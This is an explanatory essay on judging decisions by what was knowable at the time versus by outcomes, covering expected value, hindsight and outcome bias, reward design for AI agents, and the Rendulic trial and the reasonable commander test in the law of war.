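# Judging AI Decisions by What Could Be Known at the Time or by How They Turned Out

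## Good decisions, good outcomes and the part played by luck

People commonly judge a decision made under uncertainty either by the information available when it was made (the *ex ante standard*) or by what happened afterwards (the *outcome standard*). Courts, hospitals and investors have long had to choose between these standards. Companies that build AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, usually with software tools) face the same choice when they train an agent, test it, or work out why it did damage. The two standards usually lead to the same judgment because sound choices tend to end well, but the judgments can differ when chance plays a large part in the result.

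*Decision quality* means how good a choice was, given the options, probabilities and stakes as the decision-maker could have known them at the time. Later events don't change it. The decision theorist Ward Edwards wrote that "a decision is therefore a bet" (quoted in Baron and Hershey, 1988, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*), and the way to assess a bet is by its stakes and odds.

Crossing good and bad decisions with good and bad outcomes gives four combinations. Take a guest who leaves a party after several drinks and can either call a taxi or drive:

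| | Ends well | Ends badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | The guest takes a taxi and gets home. | The guest takes a taxi, and another car runs a red light and hits it. |
| **Bad decision** | The guest drives home drunk and arrives without a scratch. | The guest drives home drunk and hits a cyclist. |

In Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), the statistician Mark Otto names all four combinations of decision and outcome. The safe taxi ride is a "deserved win" and the taxi crash is a "bad beat", poker slang for losing a hand that one was well placed to win. The drunk driver who gets home has had "dumb luck", and the one who hits the cyclist gets "just deserts". Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people learn from the good result to repeat the bad decision. They can go on believing that false lesson for a long time. If, for example, one drunken trip in a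 hundred ended in a crash, a person could make fifty and still have a 60 per cent chance of never crashing.

Real cases can be hard to place in the table, even for the people who were there. Otto's own example, in Amstat News, comes from duck hunting in the United States, where officials used a model to set each season's rules. In a dry year with few ducks, the model still prescribed a generous season, partly because a heavy harvest in a poor year would yield a lot of information. The technical team went along with it, but regulators later in the process did not use their full allowance. Otto is still unsure whether the team made a good decision or a bad one that happened to turn out well, and wants good outcomes to be audited in the same way as bad ones.

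### Expected value and the three drugs

The usual measure for comparing bets is expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given that act. Feldman (2006) gives this standard definition in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, under the name "expected utility".

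EV(act) = Σ Pr(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

The term "expected value" is a little misleading, because the value may not be a possible outcome. For example, a ticket with an equal chance of paying £10 or nothing has an expected value of £5.

The philosopher Frank Jackson published a well-known test case for this idea in 1991. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) traces its structure to a 1980 book by Donald Regan. A doctor has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is certain to relieve it partially. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor cannot tell from the evidence which is which. Let partial relief be worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1000.

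| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Drug B** | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| **Drug C** | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value of drug B is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450, and drug C's is the same, so the doctor should give drug A. She knows when she prescribes it that either B or C would do better, but not which. A judge who asked only which drug was in fact best would fault her every time, and would praise a colleague who chose between B and C by tossing a coin and happened to pick the cure. Over a thousand such patients, her policy gives everyone partial relief, while the colleague's kills about five hundred.

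The result does not depend on the exact numbers. Smith discusses a version from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that values the cure at 50, death at −100 and partial relief at 40, so each gamble has an expected value of −25, compared with a certain 40 for drug A. Feldman uses 100, −100 and 75, which gives 0 compared with 75. With death at −1000, the doctor would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that B was the cure for B to be the better choice. By the table's values, a test that identified the cure would raise the result from 80 to 100, so it is worth up to 20. If such a test was quick and cheap and she skipped it, her decision to give drug A straight away looks less good.

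Feldman himself thinks expected value fails as a practical guide. By his count, American doctors can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, in any number of doses and combinations, and each choice has thousands of possible consequences. No doctor could list them all, let alone put a value and a probability on each. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a procedure to follow at the bedside, but less of one for someone judging the decision later. A reviewer can compare the handful of options that a competent doctor would have had in mind, and a gap as wide as the one between 80 and −450 would remain even if the figures were quite rough. But the reviewer cannot fairly expect the doctor to have found the best option out of millions.

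### What the facts, the evidence and the doctor's beliefs each recommend

Suppose that drug B is in fact the cure and drug C would kill the patient. Suppose also that the doctor has misread the notes. According to the notes, B and C are equally likely to be the cure, but she is convinced that it is C. There are then three answers to the question of what she ought to prescribe: drug B based on the facts, drug A based on the available evidence, and drug C based on what she believed.

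Philosophers have given these standards various names. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on a book by Zimmerman, calls them the Objective, Prospective and Subjective Views, and uses a variant of the same drug case in which a different drug is right under each view. Derek Parfit preferred to distinguish fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative senses of "wrong". The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* illustrates them with a person who snatches a baby's candy out of spite, unaware that it is poisoned. Judged by the facts, this saves a life, though by the person's own beliefs it is petty theft. If the wrapper carries a warning and a kinder person reads it but fails to draw the obvious conclusion and lets the baby eat the candy, that person has acted wrongly relative to the evidence, whatever their intentions.

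The ex ante standard judges a decision by the evidence, which is the best reading of "information available at the time." The phrase cannot mean the facts, since the doctor did not have them. It is also a poor fit for belief, because a warning on the wrapper is available even to someone who ignores it. Under a belief standard, we would excuse the doctor who misread her notes simply because she was sincere. The facts show what a better-informed adviser would have told the doctor to do, but not whether she chose well.

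Even so, the phrase is imprecise. The doctor may already know the evidence, have it in a file on her desk, or be able to get it with one telephone call. Zimmerman, whose theory rests on "available" evidence, admits that he cannot say exactly what "available" means, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers this a serious gap. Lawyers call some of this *constructive knowledge*, meaning what a decision-maker did not know but should have found out.

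A person may also run out of time to work out which option the evidence favors. Smith imagines another doctor, Harry, who can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. The worst possible outcome is −30 with no treatment, −110 with one treatment and −160 with the other. Harry has no probabilities for the outcomes, but a reliable senior colleague tells him that leaving the tremor alone does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would leave it alone anyway, and it is hard to disagree. Harry would then knowingly fail the evidence standard, much as Jackson's doctor knowingly passes up the best drug. Zimmerman argues that Jackson's case refutes the fact standard because a conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong. Smith replies that if this argument worked, Harry's case would refute the evidence standard too.

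Zimmerman answered by counting only the evidence a person has actually taken in and formed justified beliefs about. This handles Harry's case, but *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, an essay on his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that it makes it hard to say plainly that a jury wronged an innocent defendant when racial bias kept it from weighing the evidence properly. A workable ex ante standard has to allow for limits of time and calculation without excusing decision-makers who leave evidence unused through prejudice or carelessness.

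### Agents, trajectories and rewards

Much of the evidence for judging an AI agent's decisions is recorded as it works. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on text, which reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, reads the result and decides on the next step. A *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's observations and actions in one run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes this record from the *outcome*, the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

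A *reward* is a number that a training program assigns to all or part of a run and uses to make similar behaviour more or less likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, while a *process reward* scores the steps that led to it. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of outcome reward, in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, whatever the reasoning. One widely used method has the model try the same question several times, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and applies the difference equally to all the text of that attempt. If two attempts out of four succeed, the method reinforces every word of those two equally, including any bad step that happened to do no harm.

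Developers look at results mainly because results are easy to check. Anthropic points out that for programming tasks, a machine can check quickly and cheaply whether code runs and passes its tests, and get the same answer every time. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, gives the agent a real problem report from a public software project. The agent passes if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Checking the result also leaves an agent free to use a method that the test's designers never considered. Scoring the steps usually takes a human expert, who is slow and expensive, or another AI model, whose scores vary and need checking against human ones.

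The drawback of this convenience is that rewards can fail to separate the categories in the table above. Wang and colleagues had a small language model answer mathematics and programming questions many times, then sorted the attempts by whether the reasoning was valid and whether the answer was right, into "near ideal", "near-miss", "lucky guess" and "fully bad". Under existing rewards, the lucky guesses scored about as well as the near-ideal attempts, and the near-misses about as badly as the fully bad ones. The process rewards they tried also tracked the final answer much more closely than the quality of the reasoning. A near-miss in arithmetic is not quite a bad beat, though, because a slip in the last line is the model's own mistake rather than bad luck.

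*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closer to luck in the ordinary sense. In 256 invented workplaces, an agent had to choose between two tools, one that had succeeded in 80 to 93 per cent of runs and one that had succeeded in 50 to 70 per cent. The experiment covered every combination of better or worse tool and success or failure, and assigned the result regardless of which tool the agent had picked. A language model then wrote a lesson from the run, and a fresh session of the same model read that lesson and both tools' full records before picking a tool for the next job. After a chance failure of the better tool, models given the lesson chose the worse one in 11.6 per cent of cases, against 0.4 per cent for models given an irrelevant note. Lessons from lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no comparable effect, so in this experiment bad luck after a good choice misled the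 models more than good luck after a bad choice, which is what worries Otto.

### Two errors in hindsight

People who judge decisions after the event are prone to two errors that are easily confused. Suppose a surgeon recommends a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of those who have it, and the patient dies. One reviewer accepts the 8 per cent figure but rates the surgeon's decision lower than she would have if the patient had lived. This is *outcome bias*, which means rating the same decision differently because of its result, even when the probabilities are known. Another reviewer decides that anyone could have seen this patient was too weak, and that the risk must have looked more like 30 per cent. This is *hindsight bias*, which means thinking, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. The second reviewer's harsh verdict follows logically from his estimate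 of the risk, but the estimate is false.

Showing a reviewer the probabilities as they stood beforehand also partly reduces hindsight bias, but it does not reduce outcome bias. Baron and Hershey relied on this in their experiments, where people who were given the odds still showed outcome bias. They also point out that the two biases can add up in real life, because a bad result can make the risk look larger in hindsight and also count directly against the decision.

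Military law tends to disregard the result when judging commanders, under a rule named after Rendulic, a 1948 war crimes case. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies how to measure the quality of choices by people and language models. It argues that outcomes measure this quality directly only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. But Baron and Hershey allow that a result can be reasonable evidence when a judge knows little about what the decision-maker knew, and a developer with a million runs to score may have no other evidence that is as easy to use. When should a judge of an AI decision ignore the result?

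## The Rendulic judgment and the rule against hindsight

The military rule against hindsight comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army burned down nearly every building in the far north of Norway in the winter of 1944–45. He said he did it to slow a Russian pursuit, but the Russians stopped soon after they crossed the border. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, judging him by how the situation had looked to him at the time. Military lawyers still rely on this principle, though historians who have studied the wartime papers doubt that Rendulic should have benefited from it.

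### The retreat and the order to burn

Rendulic took command of the 20th Mountain Army in June 1944, when it was fighting alongside the Finns against the Soviet Union in northern Finland. On 3 September the Finns made a separate peace and gave the Germans an impossible deadline of fourteen days to leave. The judges described his position in their judgment, reprinted at length in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). Two of his three corps were in central Finland, and 400 kilometres of impassable country separated them from the third, on the Arctic coast. They had to fight their way about 1,000 kilometres to the Norwegian border over poor roads, which took three months. In mid-October the high command also recalled his four best divisions, about half his strength.

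Soviet troops attacked Rendulic's northern corps on 7 October, entered Norway on 18 October and reached the town of Kirkenes on 25 October. They then took up defensive positions near the Tana River, where they fought the Germans for the last time in early November. Nobuo Hayashi, who co-edited a recent book on the case, gives these dates in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023).

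On 28 October Hitler ordered the army to remove the whole population by force and to burn or destroy every habitable house. The idea came from Josef Terboven, the Reich Commissioner who ran occupied Norway. Rendulic passed on a similar order the next day. The prosecutors quoted one line of it in their closing speech: "Pity for the civilian population is out of place" (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for NMT 7*). In another part of the order, which the prosecution also read to the court, Rendulic asked all offices to treat the evacuation as a "relief action" and to keep the Norwegians alive. Soldiers were to arrest anyone who stayed beyond the deadline.

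This went well beyond the army's first plan. Elsewhere in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, an army witness recalls that in early October the staff meant to destroy roads, bridges, air bases and ports, gather the population into fewer places, and destroy the houses left empty.

The order of 28 October covered more than 70,000 people, according to the Norwegian museum Norsk Folkemuseum. The army burned or blew up 12,000 homes, 4,700 barns and outhouses, 150 schools and 27 churches. The judges wrote that the destruction was "as complete as an efficient army could do it", though they found no evidence that the evacuation had directly killed anyone.

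### What the two sides argued

The trial is known as the Hostages Trial because most of it concerned the shooting of civilian hostages in the Balkans. The prosecutors charged Rendulic with wanton destruction of property in Finnmark, the province at the centre of the damage. The relevant law was Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations of 1907, an international code for war on land, which forbids an army to destroy or seize enemy property unless this is "urgently required by the necessities of war".

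Rendulic's defence depended on that exception because the judges rejected military necessity as a general excuse. They wrote that an army must obey the rules even if it loses a battle or a war as a result. Rendulic could plead necessity for destroying the houses only because the article on property allows for it, so neither he nor the other defendants could use it to excuse killing hostages.

The prosecutors argued that Rendulic knew the danger had passed. By their account, the main Russian force had halted around 21 October, and when he gave the order none of his troops had seen a Russian for more than a week. The Russians had stretched their supply lines and had too few men in the area to invade Norway. He could have learned this from agents, prisoners, intercepted radio messages and reconnaissance flights. Ferdinand Jodl, one of his corps commanders, had testified that the order was plainly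 unnecessary and that he would resign his commission rather than carry it out again.

The prosecutors' timing is hard to reconcile with Hayashi's dates, which have the Russians reaching Kirkenes, well east of the Tana, only on 25 October. A witness in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript dated the last contact between the two armies to 6 November. So on 29 October Rendulic still faced an active front, even if he also had good reasons to think the Russians would go no further.

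Rendulic's lawyer, Dr Fritsch, listed many dangers in his closing argument on 6 February 1948, which is also in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript. He said the pursuers had surprised the Germans by moving large units across the tundra. Snowdrifts could block the coastal road, Highway 50, while the army was strung out along it, and Murmansk had enough shipping to land a force behind the retreating columns at any time. He argued that because bridges in Finnmark were few and easy to repair, the army also had to deny the enemy shelter, including in remote settlements. Another witness from the army said that if the Russians and Finns had attacked together that winter, "We would have been destroyed."

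Fritsch then asked the court to judge necessity from the conditions at the time and "never from the point of the actual course of subsequent events". He added that nobody could tell whether the Russians had stayed away because of the destruction. This makes it hard to judge a precaution by its result, since the attack may have failed to come because the precaution worked or because nobody needed it.

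### The acquittal and the other convictions

In their judgment of 19 February, the judges accepted most of the defence's account. They wrote that the cold and the short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, although General Dahl had testified that aircraft could fly for part of the day. They noted that gun emplacements and foxholes were still visible in Finnmark, and took these as signs that the Germans had expected an attack. The foxholes do show that, but they don't show that burning a fisherman's hut forty miles from the road would have helped the Germans meet an attack.

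The judges held that they had to consider "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time", although they wrote that one could well conclude in hindsight that there had been no military necessity. On that basis, they found that Rendulic might have made a mistake but had committed no crime.

The tribunal convicted Rendulic on the other three counts and sentenced him to twenty years in prison. In September 1943 he had ordered his troops in the Balkans to shoot or hang 50 hostages for every German killed and 25 for every German wounded. He had also pressed his commanders to carry out Hitler's orders to shoot Italian officers whose units resisted the Germans. Earlier, in Russia, he had passed on the order to shoot captured Soviet commissars. He served only a small part of the sentence. According to Fergus Murray Sculpture's *The Acquittal of Rendulic for the destruction of Finnmark*,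 a page on a personal website, the Americans cut it to ten years and he left prison in February 1951.

### "Honestly" or "reasonably"

Writers quote the central sentence of the judgment in two forms. In one, the conditions as they appeared to Rendulic were enough for him to "honestly conclude" that urgent military necessity warranted the decision. The other has "reasonably" in place of "honestly". Hayashi's article for the Lieber Institute contains both, a few paragraphs apart.

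The judges almost certainly used the word "honestly". The United Nations War Crimes Commission printed it in 1949, and it also appears in *In re List and Others (Hostages Trial)*, a law report of the same judgment. The law report refers to the Commission's volume and may have copied from it, but Fergus Murray Sculpture quotes the passage from a separate transcript, which also has "honestly".

The choice of word matters because a person can honestly believe a conclusion that is unreasonable, meaning that the evidence doesn't support it, as the doctor who misread her notes did. A court that asked only about honesty would treat a careless commander better than a careful one, because a commander who never reads his intelligence reports will make many more honest mistakes.

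The judges required more than honesty. They wrote that the facts had to be such as would justify the action after "giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities", which is much closer to a test of reasonableness. Elsewhere in the judgment they were stricter and, in effect, applied a standard of constructive knowledge. A commander deciding whether captured guerrillas counted as lawful soldiers could not "ignore obvious facts". Generals in the Balkans could not deny knowledge of reports sent to their headquarters, and if the reports were inadequate they had to ask for better ones.

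The judges never applied this duty to Finnmark. They worked out what the generals must have read about the shooting of hostages, but not what Rendulic must have read about the Russians on the Tana. If they had held him to the same duty, they would have had to answer the prosecution's points about agents, prisoners and radio intercepts. Courts today generally require a belief to be both honest and reasonable, so "reasonably" describes modern law better than it describes the judgment.

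### The argument for the rule

The judges did not lay out their reasoning in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A commander has to act without knowing the enemy's strength, equipment, fighting spirit or intentions.
2. Article 23(g) permits destruction that the necessities of war urgently require, and the commander has to judge on the spot whether they do.
3. A person is guilty of a crime only if he had a guilty intent when he acted, and later events cannot change what he intended.
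4. A court must therefore judge his decision by the situation as it appeared to him at the time (the Rendulic rule).
5. As the situation appeared to Rendulic, he could honestly conclude that necessity warranted the destruction of Finnmark.
6. He is therefore not guilty, although the danger did not in fact exist.

The acquittal depends on both the rule against hindsight and the claim that Rendulic could honestly have thought it necessary to destroy the whole province. Someone can accept the rule and still reject the claim, which is about what he knew and believed in the autumn of 1944.

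The premise about guilty intent belongs to criminal law, as does the burden of proof. The judges required the prosecution to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, so their verdict did not mean that Rendulic had decided well. Someone reviewing the decision to learn from it needs only the premise about uncertainty to rule out hindsight, and could conclude that he chose badly without calling him a criminal.

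### What historians found in the wartime papers

*Honest Errors?* (Hayashi and Lingaas, 2024) brings together historians, lawyers and ethicists to re-examine the case after 75 years. One chapter, by the historian Sven Holtsmark, is subtitled "Did He Speak the Truth?" According to Hayashi's summary for the Lieber Institute, the book's historians think Rendulic probably did not tell the truth on the main point.

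Papers from the time suggest that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region or the removal of everyone in it. He and his senior officers wanted to get the army out and saw the larger scheme as a distraction. Terboven supported it because he feared that the Norwegian government in exile would return to a liberated north and bring down his own administration and Vidkun Quisling's collaborator government. A liberated north would matter less with no people left in it. After failing to win Rendulic's support for even a voluntary evacuation, Terboven proposed total destruction on 26 October, and Hitler approved it two days later.

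The defense's own arguments hinted that Rendulic burned the province because Hitler ordered it. His lawyer, Fritsch, told the judges that Rendulic had decided on military grounds to destroy junctions, bridges, ports and the houses left empty when people moved closer together. Fritsch then said that Hitler's order called for "the same measures", plus compulsory evacuation, but the order covered every habitable house. He also defended the aim of keeping an exile government out of Finnmark, and argued that Rendulic had no excuse for disobeying. If Rendulic acted because of the order, his honest view of the Russian threat explains much less of what he did.

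The prosecutors made too little of this. In her chapter, Emily Crawford notes that they did not challenge serious inconsistencies between key witnesses, including Rendulic himself. They did not ask why he had failed to vary the destruction with the threat in each area, and they did not press the political motives hard. They did cross-examine him on Finnmark and argue in closing that he knew the Russians had halted. But they argued mostly that the destruction was unnecessary, and the judges were willing to accept that without convicting him.

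Bones and Hatlehol (2024), in *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, also find that the tribunal did not consider all the available information. Norwegian local authorities, the government in exile and the American prosecutors had worked in different ways and coordinated poorly, and as a result, much of the evidence Norway had gathered never reached the judges. The acquittal shocked the Norwegian public, in part because the main Nuremberg tribunal had convicted Rendulic's superior Alfred Jodl over the same events 500 days earlier. Both verdicts could in principle be right, because the men held different posts and may have known different things, but to show that, the judges would have had to say what each man knew.

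The judges largely took Rendulic's description of the threat at face value. They listed the uncertainties of war in general terms but never explained why the conditions in Finnmark were "sufficient" for his conclusion. Sean Watts, who traces the rule's origins in the book, says it is unclear where in international law the judges found it. They referred to the customs of civilised nations and warned against too much rigidity, but cited no treaty or earlier case that forbids second-guessing a commander.

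### Whether a bad case can produce a good rule

These criticisms do little to weaken the rule against hindsight. If the historians are right, Rendulic did not believe that total destruction was necessary, so he made no honest error for the rule to excuse. Judges with better evidence could have applied the same rule and convicted him. Hayashi similarly argues that the tribunal could have upheld the rule and still rejected the claim that Rendulic's errors were honest.

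The outcome standard might have convicted Rendulic too, but for the poor reason that the Russians stopped at the Tana. It would equally condemn a commander who had strong evidence of pursuit and destroyed only what he had to, if the enemy then turned back. And if the Russians had pushed on, the burned houses would have slowed them, and a judge who looked only at results might have praised Rendulic for carrying out Terboven's political scheme. Hayashi asks whether hindsight should be allowed when it favours the person who decided. It shouldn't be if the aim is to judge the decision, because the political motive and the excessive destruction were already there on 29 October.

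A better objection is that the rule made it easier to judge the case badly. A court that asks how things appeared to the defendant will tend to ask the defendant himself, and by then he has a strong motive to remember a threat. The word "honestly" makes this worse, since his own account is often the main evidence of his honesty. This objection seems right, and it means that the rule works only as well as the evidence about what the decision-maker knew. That is still not a reason to go back to judging by results, because the result in this case, though it favored the prosecutors, could not show the judges what was in the army's intelligence files.

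The rule's weak legal origins matter less now than in 1948, because states have since written the principle into treaties and military manuals. Hayashi expects that the rule would have emerged from another case if Rendulic had never stood trial.

### A record made before anyone needed an excuse

The judges asked one question about Finnmark, but Rendulic's army destroyed different places for different reasons over several months. The defence's own account breaks up into at least four cases:

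| Place and time | Danger the defence described | What a reviewer would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Finnmark, October 1944 | Russian troops pursuing by land | Where the daily reports placed them |
| Highway 50, from mid-November | None by land, as it had become clear that the Russians would not push on | Whether the army had really finished its demolitions by then |
| Hammerfest and the southern fjords, until January 1945 | A landing from the sea | What the army knew of ships and troops at Murmansk |
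| Settlements far from the road | Remote houses giving the enemy winter shelter | Whether anyone on the army staff had asked for this before 28 October |

The case for destruction is strongest in the first row and gets weaker with time and distance. By early December the high command had told Rendulic's army that a Russian division that had faced it in Lapland was now in East Prussia. Fritsch dismissed this because there had been dozens of other divisions and nobody knew where they were. One division is weak evidence, but a reviewer with a dated file could see whether anyone in the army had asked for more evidence.

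In each place the reviewer would also have to compare total destruction with the narrower plan from early October. The danger to the army was grave, and a commander may take drastic precautions against an unlikely disaster. But Rendulic had an alternative that would have wrecked the roads and ports and left many people's homes standing. To defend his decision, he would have to show that burning the remaining houses added enough safety to be urgently necessary, not just that doing nothing was too risky. The judges never asked him to show this.

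Rendulic's later explanations are a poor guide to any of this. In what appears to be his testimony in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, he says that removing the population was the best thing for them because they could not have survived the winter in a destroyed country, though his own army was destroying it. Hayashi thinks his plea of military necessity was most likely a rationalisation made up afterwards to cover Terboven's project.

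The judges knew that documents from the time are better evidence. In a passage in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, they wrote that statements in German army records that counted against the defendants came close to admissions. But documents from the time can also be dishonest. Rendulic called the evacuation a relief action in the order itself, and some defendants claimed that units, to satisfy their superiors, had reported shooting more people than they did. For Finnmark, the most useful papers would be routine ones that nobody wrote to justify the burning, such as patrol reports, radio intercepts and shipping counts. Someone reviewing an AI agent's decision likewise needs a log of what the agent saw before it acted, and should not rely on the explanation it gives when asked.

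## The reasonable commander test in today's law

The judges who acquitted Rendulic asked whether he had made an honest mistake. Lawyers today usually also ask whether the mistake was reasonable. Under the reasonable commander test, they ask what a competent commander would have concluded in the same circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. According to the lawyer Yasmin Naqvi's summary of current law, reported in the Lieber Institute article, a commander who passes this test has not broken the law of war even if he turns out to be wrong.

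The German bombing of Wieluń, a Polish town, shows why an honest belief is not enough. Some historians think the airmen who attacked it at dawn on 1 September 1939 believed that Polish troops were there. Piątkowski points out in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (2013) that the Germans sent two reconnaissance aircraft ahead, that fog hid the town from them, and that the dive bombers took off anyway. The two countries were still at peace, so there was no emergency. Piątkowski concludes that the attack was deliberate, but even a commander who sincerely expected troops there would have failed the test by not waiting for a clear view.

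### What the treaty requires

Most of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions' protection of civilians. The rule of distinction forbids armies to aim attacks at civilians. The rule of proportionality, in Article 51, allows an attack on a military target even if it also kills civilians, unless it "may be expected" to do harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage "anticipated".

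Both sides of that comparison are forecasts. A strike that gave every sign of being safe does not become disproportionate because a school bus turns the corner while the bomb is falling, and a strike that would probably kill thirty people to destroy one truck is still unlawful if all thirty happen to be out for the day. The treaty's "expected" is less precise than the expected value in the three-drug example, because the treaty provides no scale for weighing lives against military advantage. The commander has to use judgment.

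The precautions in Article 57 require an attacker to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian, to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Reasonableness enters the law most clearly through the duty to verify, because a commander who could have checked and did not has broken Article 57 even if he sincerely believed the target was military.

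The duty to call off an attack means that a commander's legal position can change within minutes. In 1999 a NATO pilot bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, a lawful target, without knowing that a train was about to cross it, and the bomb hit the train. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing and fired again, and the second bomb hit the train too. Ten people died. According to *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), the committee that reviewed the case for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal could not agree whether the second shot was reckless but advised against an investigation.

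Several states attached declarations about hindsight when they ratified the Protocol. Germany declared in 1991 that a decision must be judged by all the information available to the responsible person at the time, "and not on the basis of hindsight". Britain's declaration refers to commanders' own assessment of information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Canada, Italy and the Netherlands made similar statements.

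Military manuals are less consistent. Under New Zealand's manual, a decision is not unlawful if the commander "honestly believed" that a civilian building was a military target, while the American manual refers to good faith and available information. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) quotes both passages, neither of which mentions reasonableness. This omission matters less because commanders also have a duty to take precautions.

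The best-known judicial wording of the test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. In 2003 the judges of the Yugoslav tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. By that wording, a commander who has the right reports must also read them competently, which the doctor who misread her notes did not do.

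### When a breach is also a crime

A commander who breaks these rules commits a war crime only if he also had a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about which states of mind count. A negligent commander fails to notice a serious risk to civilians that he should have noticed, while a reckless one notices the risk and attacks anyway. The Protocol's most serious category of breach requires an attack on civilians to be "wilful". In the Galić case, the judges held that a reckless attack can be wilful but a negligent one cannot. Hathaway and Khan show that the International Committee of the Red Cross has taken the same view for decades.

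The International Criminal Court (ICC) sets a higher bar for conviction. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused must have meant to cause the harm or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A man who honestly mistakes a wedding party for a column of fighters does not intend to attack civilians, so he is not guilty, even if any sensible officer would have seen the difference. In 2007, a panel of ICC judges read Article 30 to cover people who knowingly accept a risk, but the court's appeal judges rejected that reading in 2014.

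So the ICC remains close to the word "honestly" in the Rendulic judgment, while "reasonably" matters mainly in deciding whether there was a breach. Some lawyers want to change this. Nobuo Hayashi argues in the Lieber Institute article that the ICC should accept only reasonable mistakes, since otherwise a commander could protect himself by deliberately not finding out the facts. That danger is real, but the ICC's statute is hard to read his way because an unreasonable belief negates intent as much as a reasonable one does. Piątkowski found textbook writers divided on the point, and in 2013 he knew of no defendant who had tried this defence at the ICC or the earlier tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

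Other courts can be stricter. Hathaway and Khan argue that the drafters of the Rome Statute chose a narrow standard because the ICC takes only the gravest cases, which leaves national courts free to punish recklessness. National courts can also use ordinary criminal law. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men over the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 above Ukraine in 2014 and killed 298 people. The judges thought the missile crew had probably taken the airliner for a military plane, but still found intent and premeditation because the crew had meant to shoot down an aircraft and kill the people in it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller had argued in 2014 that such a mistake would make the attack murder but not a war crime.

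### One strike in four versions

Suppose an informant tells a commander that an enemy rocket unit has its headquarters in a farmhouse. The commander has a drone free all day and no urgent need to attack.

In version A, she has the drone watch the house for eight hours and asks a second informant. Both confirm the report. She orders the strike, which kills the unit's officers and nobody else. In version B, she does the same and sees the same evidence, but the enemy has deceived both informants and parked two army trucks outside. The strike kills a family of nine. In version C, the first informant's report is five months old. She believes it, leaves the drone on the ground and orders the strike that morning. The rocket unit has already moved out, and the family dies. In version D, the drone shows that only the family is there, and she orders the strike anyway to frighten the village. The bomb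 fails to explode and nobody is hurt.

| Version | Breach of the law of war? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Accurate information | No | No |
| **B.** Reasonable mistake | Probably not, but lawyers disagree | No |
| **C.** Honest but careless mistake | Yes | Not at the ICC; possibly elsewhere, if she was reckless |
| **D.** Unlawful attack that harms nobody | Yes | Yes under the Rome Statute's wording; not a "grave breach" of the Protocol |

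The commander made the same decision in A and B, so the ex ante standard requires the same judgment of her in both. The family dies in both B and C, but she could have saved them by flying a drone she already had only in C. The decision in D is the worst of the four, although its result is better than those in B and C.

Version C resembles the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. According to Pacholska, lawyers commonly regard such an attack, carried out without all feasible precautions, as breaching both the duty of precaution and the rule of distinction. The US military disciplined sixteen people but charged none with a crime, on the grounds that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. To convict the commander in version C of recklessness, a prosecutor would need evidence that she realised the old report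 might be wrong and did not care.

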